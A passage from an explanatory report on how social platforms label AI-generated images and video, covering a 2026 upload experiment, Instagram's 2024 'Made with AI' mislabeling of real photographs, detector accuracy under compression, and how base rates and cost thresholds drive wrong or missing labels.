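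| Platform | Uploads labeled | Labels probably visible on the post | Files with valid Content Credentials labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 8 | 11 of 11 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 10 | 7 of 11 |
| X | 7 of 17 | 7 | 7 of 11 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 4 | 3 of 5 |

The third column needs some explanation because six of Instagram's labels and one of YouTube's have a different symbol from the rest in the published results. The totals add up only if these count as labels. The symbol probably marks notices that appear only in the post's description, since the researchers found such notices on these two platforms and not on the others. If so, Instagram put a visible label on 47% of the files and TikTok on 59%, so Instagram has the highest overall score but falls behind TikTok on labels that people would see while scrolling.

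Instagram put its six less visible notices on the files from CapCut and Adobe, the HappyHorse video and the Luma image. CapCut and Adobe both make editing software, so Instagram may have mistaken their fully generated files for AI-modified ones, which get no label on the post itself under Meta's rules. That can't explain the Luma image, which had no machine-readable data to misread. Instagram's notice in the description reads "Likely made with AI", and the word "likely" suggests that Instagram is estimating from the picture itself.

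Every platform labeled all the files made with its own company's tools, an improvement on 2025, when Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly missed theirs. Platforms labeled files from other companies' tools less consistently. X labeled everything from its sister product Grok, and from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway, but nothing from CapCut or Adobe, although those files also had valid Content Credentials. TikTok labeled Adobe's video but not its image, and missed both OpenAI files. This was less than two months after C2PA welcomed TikTok to its steering committee and praised the company's experience with Content Credentials.

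In the Post's 2025 test, YouTube was the only platform that disclosed anything about the Sora video. In 2026, Instagram and X labeled a new Sora video, and YouTube and TikTok did not. The two videos came from different versions of the tool, and one file per test is little evidence of a platform's general performance. Still, a YouTube user could reasonably expect the same generator's output to get the same treatment a year later.

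Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts they could and checked them again. TikTok and YouTube allowed all downloads, Instagram only videos and X only images. Most of the original metadata and Content Credentials were gone. The watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools could read were still there, but this finding covers nine downloads at most, because only four of the 17 files had such a watermark and some of those could not be downloaded from every platform.

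Only TikTok consistently wrote information about its own AI labels into the files, both as metadata and as Content Credentials. If someone downloads a labeled video from TikTok and posts it on another platform, that platform can read from the file that the video is AI-made. YouTube added C2PA data to some of its files. An AI-made video that goes from Instagram to another platform would usually arrive with no metadata, so the second platform would need a watermark detector or a classifier to recognize it as AI-made.

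This may help explain why so few reposts are labeled, such as the Haifa video, which closely matched one on TikTok. Platforms also gain little from keeping provenance data after an upload, because it mainly benefits competitors and their users. That is probably one reason so few platforms do it.

### Why Instagram's result rose from 14% to 82%

Instagram labeled about one file in seven in Indicator's second audit, published in March 2026, and 14 of 17 in the September experiment six months later. The choice of tools and the counting of less visible notices probably don't explain much of the gap. Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Instagram gave a normal label to all five files from those companies in the September experiment. If each file had independently had the earlier one-in-seven chance of being labeled, that would happen about once in 17,000 tries.

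The better explanation is that Instagram changed which metadata it reads. From Indicator's results, IPTC inferred that in March Instagram looked for the plain IPTC field but ignored Content Credentials. Meta AI used the plain field, while Google and OpenAI put the same information inside Content Credentials, where Instagram would not have found it. By September Instagram labeled every file with valid Content Credentials, which it probably could not have done by reading the plain field alone.

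Instagram may also have added or extended a classifier. The label on the Luma image suggests this, as do complaints from the weeks before the experiment. According to gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), Instagram was putting AI labels on photos edited only to remove the background in the design program Canva, while some generated images went unlabeled. The new system may therefore have caught more synthetic files partly by mislabeling more real ones. The experiment can't test this, because the researchers uploaded no real photographs.

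Differences in method probably account for some of the rest. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that the device used for uploading affected the outcome, perhaps because phone apps and websites process files differently before sending them. Rijsbosch and colleagues waited a full day before checking, which would catch labels that Instagram adds late. They warn that using a single account over a short period may have affected their results. Instagram's true labeling rate for files straight from a major generator could easily be 60% or 90%, but it is very unlikely to still be 14%.

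### Which failures effort would fix

The platforms left 23 of the 59 uploads unlabeled. Five of these were Luma files, which had no machine-readable signal. The other 18 arrived with at least one standard signal or tag, so missing data can explain only about a fifth of the failures in this experiment.

Ten of the 18 had valid Content Credentials, and Instagram labeled all ten. TikTok, X and YouTube missed something that a competitor had detected. The price of the standard isn't an obstacle, because C2PA charges no royalties and its open specification lets anyone build free software to read the records. Large platforms have to run that software on a huge number of uploads, but they already process every one of them.

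Part of reading provenance data is harder than it sounds, because companies write the data in different ways. In March, IPTC found that LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not the plain field. Pinterest looked for both, but recognized only OpenAI's simpler Content Credentials and not Google's more complex ones. OpenAI and Google were using different versions of the specification. IPTC advises generators to write the information in both places, so that a platform that reads only one still finds it. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), published in July, suggests a labeling workflow that should reduce such mismatches if companies follow it.

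Whether a platform acts on the plain tags depends more on willingness than on skill. X ignored the IPTC field in Meta's image, though TikTok evidently recognized it, and no platform labeled the Kling image despite its "AIGC" tag. Anyone can forge such a tag, so platforms may have some reason to be cautious. But a person who falsely marks a file as AI-made mostly harms their own post, so the case for ignoring the tag altogether is weak.

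Reading watermarks takes cooperation between companies as well as money. TikTok missed the images from OpenAI and Runway even though both contained SynthID, so it apparently wasn't checking for that watermark. It can't check for a watermark at scale unless the company behind it provides a suitable detector. Companies have some reason to be careful about sharing detectors, since a widely available one also helps people find out when the watermark stops working. Agreements between platforms and generator companies could limit that risk, because the detector wouldn't have to be public.

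If platforms did all of this, a file uploaded straight from a major generator would almost always get a label. The experiment was closer to this case than real feeds are, because real uploads have often been through a screenshot, a messaging app or another platform first and lost much of their provenance data. Some of this loss could be prevented if earlier platforms stopped stripping the data, or if generators added a watermark as well as metadata.

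None of these repairs help with files that never had a signal. Such files come from tools like Luma's and from models that people run on their own computers without marking. EU law has required generators to mark their output since August 2026, with four extra months for existing systems, so companies may yet add the missing data, but someone running a model at home can still leave it out. For these files, the platform can use only the uploader's disclosure and a classifier.

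## How "Made with AI" ended up on real photographs in 2024

Provenance data can also lead a platform to put an AI label on a real photograph. Instagram began doing this within weeks after Meta introduced the "Made with AI" label in May 2024. Photographers complained, and Meta renamed the label in July. In September, it stopped showing the label directly on posts that had only been edited with AI tools.

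### From "significantly altered" to "Made with AI"

According to *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Oversight Board recommended in the Biden clip case that Meta add a notice to "significantly altered" content, whether or not anyone had used AI. Meta instead planned to label a post as made with AI whenever its systems found an AI signal in the file or the uploader declared AI use. The Board said it was pleased with the plan.

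Someone has to judge what an edit did to a picture to decide whether the alteration is significant. Meta's test instead checked whether the file contained a signal, which software can do for every upload. This made the test much easier to apply to millions of posts, but the result no longer depended on how much of the picture had changed.

Meta requires people to declare realistic AI video and audio but not images, so whether a picture got a label depended on the data in its file unless the uploader volunteered the information.

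### Photographers complain

PetaPixel, a photography news site, reported one of the first cases on 28 May. Photographer Peter Yan had asked Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, why his photograph of Mount Fuji carried the label. Yan wrote that he had only cleaned up some spots in Photoshop. *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) reports that he had also removed a trash bin with a generative AI tool. Mosseri asked in reply whether Instagram had added the label automatically. The label was gone by the time the article came out.

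Eric Paré photographs light paintings, long exposures of moving lights that can look unreal, on the salt flats of Bolivia. Instagram labeled his images even though he had also posted a photo of his camera's screen to show that they were real. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) reports that he had run them through an AI program that removes noise, the speckling common in low light. When he posted screenshots of the same pictures, Instagram did not label them.

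In the Adobe forum thread *Meta tags images as "Made with AI" if You Use Gen Fill*, SK321 (2024) described using Photoshop's AI to widen the backgrounds of photographs to fit Instagram's format, and objected that Instagram offered no way to remove the resulting label. The thread has drawn nearly 48,000 views.

In June, the label appeared on better-known pictures, including one of the Kolkata Knight Riders, an Indian cricket team, lifting a trophy they had just won, and a basketball photograph by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. PetaPixel's *Meta is ‘Evaluating’ After Backlash Against Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tags* (2024) reported that by 27 June, Meta said it was "evaluating" its approach.

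### What PetaPixel's tests showed

Meta said only that it relied on signals shared across the industry. PetaPixel edited photographs with one tool at a time and posted them on Instagram to find out which edits triggered the label. It also posted images from several generators. The results below come from its May article and *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024).

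| What PetaPixel posted | "Made with AI" label |
|---|---|
| Photo with a dust speck removed by Generative Fill, which replaces a selected area with AI-made pixels | Yes |
| Photo with a dog turned into a kitten by Generative Fill | Yes |
| Photo extended past its edges by Generative Expand | Yes |
| Photo with a speck removed by Photoshop's older retouching tools | No |
| Photo with leaves or a lamppost removed by Generative Remove, another AI tool | No |
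| Photo edited with AI noise reduction or Sky Replacement | No |
| Image from OpenAI's DALL-E, Adobe's Firefly or Meta's own generator | Yes |
| Screenshot of the image from Meta's generator, with Meta's visible mark still on it | No |
| Image from the online version of Stable Diffusion | No |

So the label depended on which tool had edited the picture, not on what the edit had changed. Removing a speck with Generative Fill gave practically the same picture as removing it with the Clone Stamp, which copies nearby pixels over it, but only the first got a label. A replaced sky got no label, even though it can change the weather or the time of day in a news photograph.

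PetaPixel also opened a labeled photo in Photoshop, copied the picture into a blank document and saved it. Instagram did not label the new file, though the picture looked the same, so it must have been responding to data in the original file. PetaPixel found a C2PA record naming Firefly in a file edited with Generative Fill, but only a brief mention of Firefly in an ordinary metadata field in one edited with Generative Remove. Adobe said Generative Remove was still in early access and that the company would attach Content Credentials once the tool became generally available.

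These were small tests from one account, so they can't show how many real photographs Instagram mislabeled. But they are good evidence of what triggered the label, because PetaPixel could repeat the same edit with different tools and see the label appear or disappear.

They don't explain every complaint. Adobe's AI noise reduction did not trigger the label, yet Paré blamed a noise-reduction program for his label. He may have used another company's program that recorded its use of AI in the file, which would also explain why his screenshots went unlabeled. Julien Cadot, a professional skater, found the label on a video and didn't know why. His case is harder to explain because the Oversight Board later found that Meta could automatically label only still images.

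### Souza and the cropping tool

Unlike Yan, Souza said he had not used AI at all. He told TechCrunch that Instagram practically forced the label on him, according to heise's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*. Heise reports that he suspected a change in how Adobe's software saves JPEG files, while Infopackets' *Meta AI Image Warnings Backfire* reports that he blamed cropping in an Adobe program. These may be parts of the same explanation, since he would have cropped the picture before saving it, but neither report describes a test of his guess.

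An ordinary crop only removes pixels and needs no AI, but rotating a photograph to straighten it leaves empty wedges in the corners, which the program has to trim off or fill. DIYPhotography's *Instagram is now labeling real photos as “Made with AI”* describes a real portrait from Coney Island that got the label, and reports a theory that Photoshop's new crop tool had filled a sliver in one corner.

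PetaPixel's tests make this theory plausible, because Generative Expand appears as an option during cropping and triggers the label. But according to the Coney Island account, the sliver came from "content aware fill", an older tool that PetaPixel found did not trigger it. The photographer may have had the name wrong, or the label may have had another cause. Souza may have used generative AI without noticing, Adobe's software may have recorded AI use that never happened, or Instagram may have misread the file. His account fits all three explanations, and someone would have had to examine the file's metadata to tell them apart.

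### Three different faults

Press reports and photographers described all these cases as Instagram falsely labeling real photographs as AI. Three faults caused the cases, and each needed a different fix.

A real photograph can be labeled because its file wrongly records AI use. If Souza was right that he used no AI and that Adobe's software was to blame, this is what happened to him, and only Adobe could have fixed it. None of the 2024 reports demonstrated such a case. PetaPixel did demonstrate the opposite error with Generative Remove, where the file lacked a record of AI use and Instagram missed the edit.

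Real photographs were also mislabeled because Instagram read correct data too coarsely. In the Generative Fill tests, Photoshop correctly recorded that AI had changed part of the picture, but Instagram treated that record as describing where the whole picture came from. As a result, a photograph with one speck of dust removed got the same label as an image generated entirely by DALL-E.

IPTC's metadata standard already distinguished partly AI-generated pictures from fully generated ones. Its term for the former, "Composite with Trained Algorithmic Media", covers edits made with Generative Fill and Generative Expand. Google's search engine began reading the term on 9 July 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Extracts Composite Images With Trained Algorithmic Media Types* (2024). IPTC later clarified the plain-language names of its terms and now calls fully generated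 media "Created using Generative AI".

Meta's share of the blame depends on which term Photoshop wrote after a retouch. PetaPixel found a source type in the file but didn't say which one. If Photoshop wrote the term for partial AI use, Meta ignored a distinction it could have read, but if it wrote the term for full generation, Adobe shared the blame. Andy Parsons of Adobe told PetaPixel that the C2PA standard was designed to express whether AI had made the whole image. But Meta said it was working with other companies to improve the process, which could mean that some editing tools had to change what they wrote. Meta probably deserves most of the blame, because it showed one phrase for every AI signal without checking what common editing tools recorded.

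The last fault is that the wording misleads even when it is literally true. AI did make some of the pixels in Yan's photograph, where the trash bin had been. But "Made with AI" could mean either that AI was one of the tools or that AI made the picture, and photographers feared that their followers would take it the second way. Better metadata would not have helped, because Instagram could have known exactly what Yan had done and still used the same misleading phrase.

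Wittenberg and colleagues found that a neutral label makes people less likely to believe content, and companies' experience fits that finding. The first lesson in Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content* is that many people take such a label as a judgment of whether the content is true. That interpretation harms photographers whose work depends on having been at the scene.

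### "AI info" and the September change

On 1 July, Meta changed "Made with AI" to "AI info". It conceded that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations" and gave retouching tools as an example. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) pointed out that the same images still got the label. Meta was still likely to label a photograph lightly retouched in Photoshop and to miss an image from a generator that left no signal.

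Meta renamed the label "AI info," but a spokesperson confirmed that the text behind it would stay the same, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. Someone who tapped on the label found a general description of generative AI and a statement that Meta may add the notice when it can read AI signals, so they could not learn whether AI had removed a speck or generated the scene.

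PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) quotes Meta's 12 September update, which set different rules for edited and fully generated content. Starting the following week, Meta would move "AI info" to the post's menu for content that its systems detected as "only modified or edited by AI tools". Fully generated content would keep the label on the post. Meta would also say whether the label came from signals in the file or from the uploader.

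Viewers now had to tap the three dots on a post with an edited image, scroll to "AI info" and open it to see a note that AI may have modified the content, according to Engadget's *Meta hides warning labels for AI-edited images*.

The July change dealt with the misleading wording, and the September change with the failure to distinguish AI edits from fully generated images. Neither dealt with wrong data from editing programs, so if a program recorded a real photograph as fully AI-generated, Instagram would still label it on the post. If the program recorded only an edit, the photographer would be much better off than before, because hardly anyone would find the note.

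### What the fix cost viewers

The changes almost certainly reduced the harm to photographers, because the edits PetaPixel had used to trigger the label, such as removing a speck, should no longer have put one in plain view. Meta does not appear to have published how many real photographs carried the label before or after the changes.

Viewers lost information in both steps. In July, Meta replaced "Made with AI" with the vaguer "AI info" on every labeled image, including images made entirely with AI, for which the old label was accurate and nobody had been complaining. Once Meta had separated generated from edited images in September, it could have restored the clearer wording for generated ones, but it kept "AI info" for both. Meta's October 2024 figures showed that hardly anyone opens the label, so nearly every viewer saw only those two words.

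The September change also hid the label on edits that can mislead people. "Only modified" covers the removed speck, but it also covers a photograph of a real rally in which someone uses Generative Fill to put a gun in a protester's hand. Most of that picture is a photograph, so the label moves to the menu, whereas the original rule would have shown "Made with AI" in plain view. Engadget raised this worry at the time, since people spread misinformation with doctored photographs as well as with fully generated images.

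Adobe had argued for a distinction similar to the one Meta adopted. Parsons said platforms should call an image AI-made only when AI generated all of it, and should otherwise let people view the full record of edits. Adobe has a commercial interest in this position because it sells the editing tools whose users were complaining. Its proposal would still have given viewers more information than Meta did, since Meta tells them only that AI may have modified the picture, not what it changed.

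### Meta's own account

In *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study for the Partnership on AI released in November 2024, Meta described discovering that even minor AI edits led to the "Made with AI" label, which surprised many creators. It then changed the label's name to cover content edited with AI as well as content made with it. Meta's surprise is harder to excuse than the creators', because a rule that treats every AI signal the same will label minor edits unless somebody adds an exception.

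Other parts of the case study help explain why Meta didn't go back to asking whether an alteration was significant. Meta expects AI to be part of most online content before long, so a notice that AI was involved will convey very little. Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* therefore recommends defining which uses of AI are "material", meaning that they change what the content conveys. It says that photorealistic AI content and edits that show people doing things they didn't do are typically material, while color correction and noise removal typically aren't. But it notes that no list can be complete, because a color correction that changes a politician's skin color is clearly material.

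Relying on creators to disclose their use of AI would not solve the problem either. One social media platform told the Partnership on AI that many creators did not know they had made an AI edit that could trigger a label. The organization didn't name the platform, but the only social media companies in that round of case studies were Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. A photographer who straightens a horizon, and whose software fills in the corners, may honestly answer "no" when asked about using AI, even if the file records an AI edit.

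Some platforms also told the Partnership on AI that in 2024, with many elections under way, they would rather apply too many AI labels than too few. This goes against the expectation that complaints from the people harmed by mislabeling will lead platforms to avoid it. At Meta, though, that preference lasted only until photographers objected. Meta renamed the label five weeks after Yan's case became public and moved it for edited images about ten weeks after that.

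Meta made no comparably quick change to address missing labels. The Heise article that covered Souza's complaint also described whole Facebook groups full of unlabeled AI pictures of tiny houses, with nonsensical staircases and dishwashers inside sinks. Detecting AI images that arrive without signals is much harder than renaming a label, so the difference in speed doesn't prove that Meta cared less about viewers than about photographers. But restoring "Made with AI" for fully generated images would have been about as easy as the July change, and Meta didn't do it.

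In February 2025, Meta used a more precise rule for advertisements made with its own AI tools. If the tools add a photorealistic AI-generated person, Meta puts the label beside the word "Sponsored" instead of in the menu (Meta, 2025). The rule depends on what AI added to the picture, which is closer to what the Oversight Board had originally asked for. Meta can apply it more easily to these ads because its own tools made the change, so it doesn't have to infer the change from another company's metadata.

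## Detection without provenance data, and how many real works it mislabels

When a file has no provenance data or declaration, the platform must rely on its classifier, which will miss some synthetic posts and flag some real ones. The number of real works labeled as AI depends on the classifier's accuracy, the share of uploads that are AI-made and the threshold the platform chooses.

### From a post to a score to a label

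Developers build a classifier by running software on many images of known origin and adjusting it until AI-made images get high scores and real ones get low scores. The classifier can then score any new image, usually between 0 and 1. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how social media feeds could credit AI content, used a detector of this kind and counted every image with a score of at least 0.5 as AI-generated. The detector scored each image as a whole and could not show which part AI had made. In a test on 400 images, it flagged some real ones as AI-generated.

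A detector's score depends on the examples its developers used, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that an image has a 50% chance of being AI-made. The threshold for flagging an image therefore has to come from measuring errors. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) did this using only real photographs, setting the threshold at the score that only 5% of a held-out set exceeded. The detector should then wrongly flag about 5% of similar photographs. This method suits platforms, which have plenty of real photographs but don't know which generator people will use next.

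Pandey's detector looks for a trace that many image generators leave. These generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Compressing and decoding the finished picture again hardly changes it, because it already has the form the decoder produces. A camera photograph changes more. Pandey trained the detector on 5,000 real photographs and on copies that had been compressed and decoded once. With the 5% threshold, it caught 87.5% of the AI images from eight generators, slightly more than a detector trained on 162,000 AI images.

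A detector with a higher threshold mislabels fewer real photographs but misses more AI images, so its catch rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

### How accuracy falls on new generators and compressed files

The 87.5% figure comes from images that had been through little handling. Pandey also tested a version of the method that needs no training, on images from several releases of the generator Stable Diffusion. It caught 94% to 100% of the images when it used the decoder from the release that made them, but 7% to 42% when it used a nearly identical decoder from another release.

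Video detectors have the same problem. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave the first frame of each clip and a description to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 synthetic versions. They ran seven existing detectors on both sets.

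A detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen AI video higher than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. On earlier public tests, the seven detectors had AUCs between 67.6% and 98.6%. On the new clips, their average AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the real clips, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the synthetic ones, while flagging clips at random would have caught 5%.

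These clips are a hard test because each synthetic one starts from a genuine frame. But *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (January 2026) found similar weakness on more general footage. VideoSwin, one of the classifiers it tested, had an average AUC of 52% across eleven generators.

Liang and colleagues also tested general-purpose AI models that can interpret video. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right about 63% of the time when real and synthetic clips counted equally. GPT-5.5 classified nearly every clip as real, so it correctly identified more than 99% of the real clips but fewer than 5% of the synthetic ones. A platform using it this way would mislabel almost no real videos but would leave nearly all synthetic ones unlabeled.

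High scores on older tests can come from clues that have nothing to do with how the footage or image looks. Skyra, a model trained to detect AI video, caught 34% of one generator's clips when their lengths varied and 96% when all lasted about five seconds. In its training data, a clip that ended at exactly five seconds was more likely to be synthetic. When the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers without changing the pictures, Skyra lost most of its advantage over guessing. Pandey found a similar flaw in a popular collection of web images, where every real image was exactly 500 pixels wide and only one of 11,170 AI images was.

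Compression weakens the traces that detectors use. Resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered the catch rate of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points. Liang and colleagues simulated video sharing by re-encoding clips, halving their resolution, reducing them to eight frames a second and adding a news badge. Models trained to detect synthetic video then caught 1.4% of the synthetic clips, down from 46.0%. The badge alone made the models more likely to classify a clip as real, so synthetic clips from fake news pages may evade detection partly because of their news branding.

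In those tests compression mostly hid synthetic videos, but it can also make real images look synthetic. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports that saving images in WebP, a common web format, raised the scores of real images by 0.9 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on the underlying model, and hardly changed those of AI images. If the scores of real images follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 2% of uncompressed real images would flag roughly 12% to 17% of them after a shift that large. A correction for compression removed most of the shift, but it also lowered the scores of compressed AI images by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, which made them harder to detect.

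Combining detectors helps less than expected because several may fail on the same files. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined five detectors, three of which depend on fine detail that compression removes. The combination mislabeled 106 of 2,000 images, including 66 real ones that it flagged as AI. The mislabeled images were noticeably more compressed than the rest.

Platforms may have better classifiers than these. They can train on far more examples, scan the original upload before compressing it, and consider the account's history as well as the content. But many files have already been through another platform or a messaging app, which often compresses them. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how much better the platforms' classifiers are.

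### How a small error rate produces many wrong labels

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10% are AI-made. Its classifier catches 80% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. It therefore labels 80,000 AI posts, misses 20,000, and mislabels 18,000 of the 900,000 real posts. About 18% of the 98,000 labels are wrong, even though the classifier flags only 2% of real posts.

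There are nine real posts for every AI post, so a small share of the real posts is still a large number. The result changes with the base rate, which is the share of all uploads that are AI-made, and with the false positive rate:

| Base rate | False positive rate | AI posts labeled | Real posts labeled | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8,000 | 19,800 | 71% |
| 10% | 2% | 80,000 | 18,000 | 18% |
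| 10% | 0.1% | 80,000 | 900 | 1.1% |
| 30% | 2% | 240,000 | 14,000 | 5.5% |

The video detectors that Liang and colleagues tested would do much worse. If 10% of a million videos were synthetic, detectors set to a 5% false-positive rate would label 45,000 real videos and between 2,800 and 7,500 synthetic ones as synthetic, so roughly nine in ten labels would be wrong.

The base rate varies between kinds of content, and outsiders rarely know it. The streaming service Deezer said in April 2026 that 44% of new uploads, or 75,000 tracks a day, were AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. Deezer uses its own detection tool, so the figure probably includes that tool's mistakes. If the figure is about right, only 3% of the labels applied by the classifier in the example would be wrong on Deezer. On a site for wedding photographers,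 where synthetic uploads may be rare, most of the same classifier's labels could be wrong.

The base rate that matters for a classifier is the share of AI posts among those that other methods haven't labeled. If half of the 100,000 AI posts in the example carry readable provenance data or a declaration, the platform can label those without a classifier. The classifier then has to find the other 50,000 among the same 900,000 real posts. It labels 40,000 of them and the same 18,000 real posts, so 31% of its labels are wrong. The whole system now misses 10,000 AI posts instead of 20,000, but a label from the classifier alone is less reliable than before.

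At a 2% false positive rate, someone who posts 200 real pictures a year can expect about four wrong labels a year, compared with one every five years at 0.1%. The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly among creators. A photographer who uploads heavily compressed files, or an illustrator whose style resembles that of a popular generator, may be mislabeled repeatedly. Artists on Pinterest, which runs its own classifier, have complained of this.

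### Where a platform should put the threshold

The table holds the catch rate fixed as the false positive rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, which requires a better classifier. With the same classifier, the platform has to raise the threshold and miss more AI posts. Suppose the scores of real posts form a bell curve and those of AI posts form another of the same width, centered on a higher score. A classifier that catches 80% of AI posts at a 2% false positive rate would then catch only about 42% at 0.1%. At the stricter threshold, the platform would mislabel 17,100 fewer real posts but leave about 38,000 more AI posts unlabeled.

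Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each mistake is. Let W be the cost of a wrong label on a real post, M the cost of a missing label on an AI post, and p the probability that a particular post is AI-made. Labeling the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, because the label is wrong if the post is real. Leaving it unlabeled has an expected cost of p × M. Labeling is the cheaper choice when

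(1 − p) × W < p × M, which is the same as p > W / (W + M).

If labeling a real post as AI is as harmful as failing to label an AI post, the platform should label any post that is more likely than not to be AI. If a wrong label does four times as much harm as a missing one, the platform should label only posts that are more than 80% likely to be AI.

Labeling errors can harm a platform less than they harm the public. Suppose a missing label does as much harm as a wrong one, but most of the harm from a missing label falls on viewers and only a nineteenth falls on the platform. The platform's own M is W/19, and its bar is W / (W + W/19), or 95%. Consider 1,000 posts that each have an 80% chance of being AI-made. Labeling them all would produce 800 correct labels and 200 wrong ones, which is better for the public than labeling none. But the platform would bear 200 W of harm from the wrong labels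 and only about 42 W from the missing ones, so it leaves all 1,000 unlabeled.

With the bell curves above, the two bars give these results for the 1,000,000 uploads:

| Who bears the cost of a missing label | Bar | AI posts labeled | AI posts missed | Real posts labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform bears all of it | 50% | about 75,000 | about 25,000 | about 12,300 |
| The platform bears a nineteenth | 95% | about 37,000 | about 63,000 | about 570 |

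Both rows describe the same software. The platform in the second row misses most AI content, which is rational given the consequences it faces for each kind of mistake. An outside audit would find that it labels little of that content, and the company could truthfully reply that detection is imperfect and that it wants to avoid mislabeling real work.

The bar applies to the probability p, which depends on both the classifier's score and the base rate. At a 10% base rate, a post reaches 50% when its score is nine times as common among AI posts as among real ones, and 95% when it is 171 times as common. At a 30% base rate, those ratios fall to about 2 and 44. As AI content becomes more common, a platform that applies the rule should therefore lower its score threshold and label more posts. If it leaves the threshold unchanged, it will label fewer posts than its own rule calls for.

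The harm from labeling errors also varies from post to post. An unlabeled fabricated missile strike with 700,000 views does far more harm than an unlabeled synthetic sunset with 40. A platform could require less evidence to label posts about wars and elections, or posts that are spreading quickly, than to label holiday pictures. It could also make wrong labels less harmful by wording labels more cautiously. Instagram's "Likely made with AI" does this to some extent, and Chinese rules have a separate "suspected" category for weaker evidence.

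No platform appears to have published its threshold or its estimate of the two costs, so the 95% bar is only an illustration. The rule also can't explain every missing label. In the September 2026 upload experiment, TikTok, X and YouTube failed to label some files with valid Content Credentials. For those files p is close to 100%, which would clear any plausible bar. A platform that had read the credentials would gain by leaving the files unlabeled only if correct labels also hurt it, for example by reducing viewing time.

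### YouTube's automatic labels

Under YouTube's system of May 2026, creators can remove a label based only on the classifier by answering "No" to the question about AI use in YouTube Studio, the site where they manage their videos. Labels based on YouTube's own tools, C2PA data or a manual review are permanent.

The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* attributes the difference between permanent labels and those creators can override to the quality of the signals, calling the signals behind permanent labels "definitive rather than probabilistic". YouTube knows which videos its own tools made, and a signed record from a generator is almost as reliable. A classifier always has a real chance of being wrong, so creators can override its labels. The article also reports that YouTube's detection can read SynthID watermarks. YouTube has not made clear whether a label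 based only on a watermark from another company's tool is permanent.

The threshold rule helps explain why reversible labels make sense. If creators can remove a wrong label quickly, it does less damage and W falls. But dishonest creators can remove correct labels too, so each correct label does less good. Suppose that reversal cuts the harm from a wrong label to a tenth and that creators remove half of the correct ones. For a platform that bears a nineteenth of the harm from missing labels, the threshold falls from 95% to 79%. The platform can label many more posts, although creators will remove some of those labels.

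This design is weakest against fakes like the Haifa video. YouTube announced the automatic label for cases in which a creator "doesn't specify whether or not they used AI", so a creator who answers "No" at upload may never get one. A creator who does get one can remove it without proving anything. The classifier is therefore most useful for labeling videos from creators who forgot to answer the question or didn't know the rule. For deliberate deception, YouTube relies on penalties for creators who repeatedly fail to declare AI use, including labels they can't remove, video takedowns and lost ad income.

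YouTube's announcement limits permanent labels to videos whose C2PA data shows they are fully AI-generated, but its help page says more broadly that creators cannot adjust labels on "content containing C2PA metadata". If YouTube applies the broader wording, a filmed video with one recorded AI edit could get a label that its creator can't remove, much like the retouched photographs on Instagram in 2024. Even under the narrower wording, a creator whose editing program wrongly recorded a video as fully AI-generated would have no simple way to correct the label.

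Manual review is less reliable than the other grounds for a permanent label, at least if reviewers judge by eye. Liang and colleagues showed their clips to 20 people without saying which were real. The viewers called real clips AI-generated 22.8% of the time and recognized synthetic ones only 60.3% of the time. For 633 of the synthetic clips, all five people who watched the clip thought it was real. YouTube's staff can also look at the account, the file and other copies of the video, so they may do much better, but a review based on looks alone shouldn't be final.

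Google's public checking tool, Verify AI, launched in early December and uses only the stronger signals. Hesse (2026) reports in *YouTube startet Tool zur Erkennung KI-generierter Videos* that anyone with a Google account can paste in a YouTube link, and the tool checks the video for SynthID and C2PA data. If it finds neither, it gives no verdict on whether the video is authentic, which keeps false accusations rare.

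In *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, Diab (2026) announced on 4 December that YouTube was starting to exclude fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts. If YouTube uses a classifier to identify these tracks, a false positive would take money from a musician, not just add a notice to a song. Excluding a track should therefore require a higher probability that it is AI-generated than labeling it would. If wrongly flagging a real track does twice as much harm as before, and missing an AI-generated one does the same harm as before, a 50% threshold rises to 67%.

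### What is known about YouTube's errors

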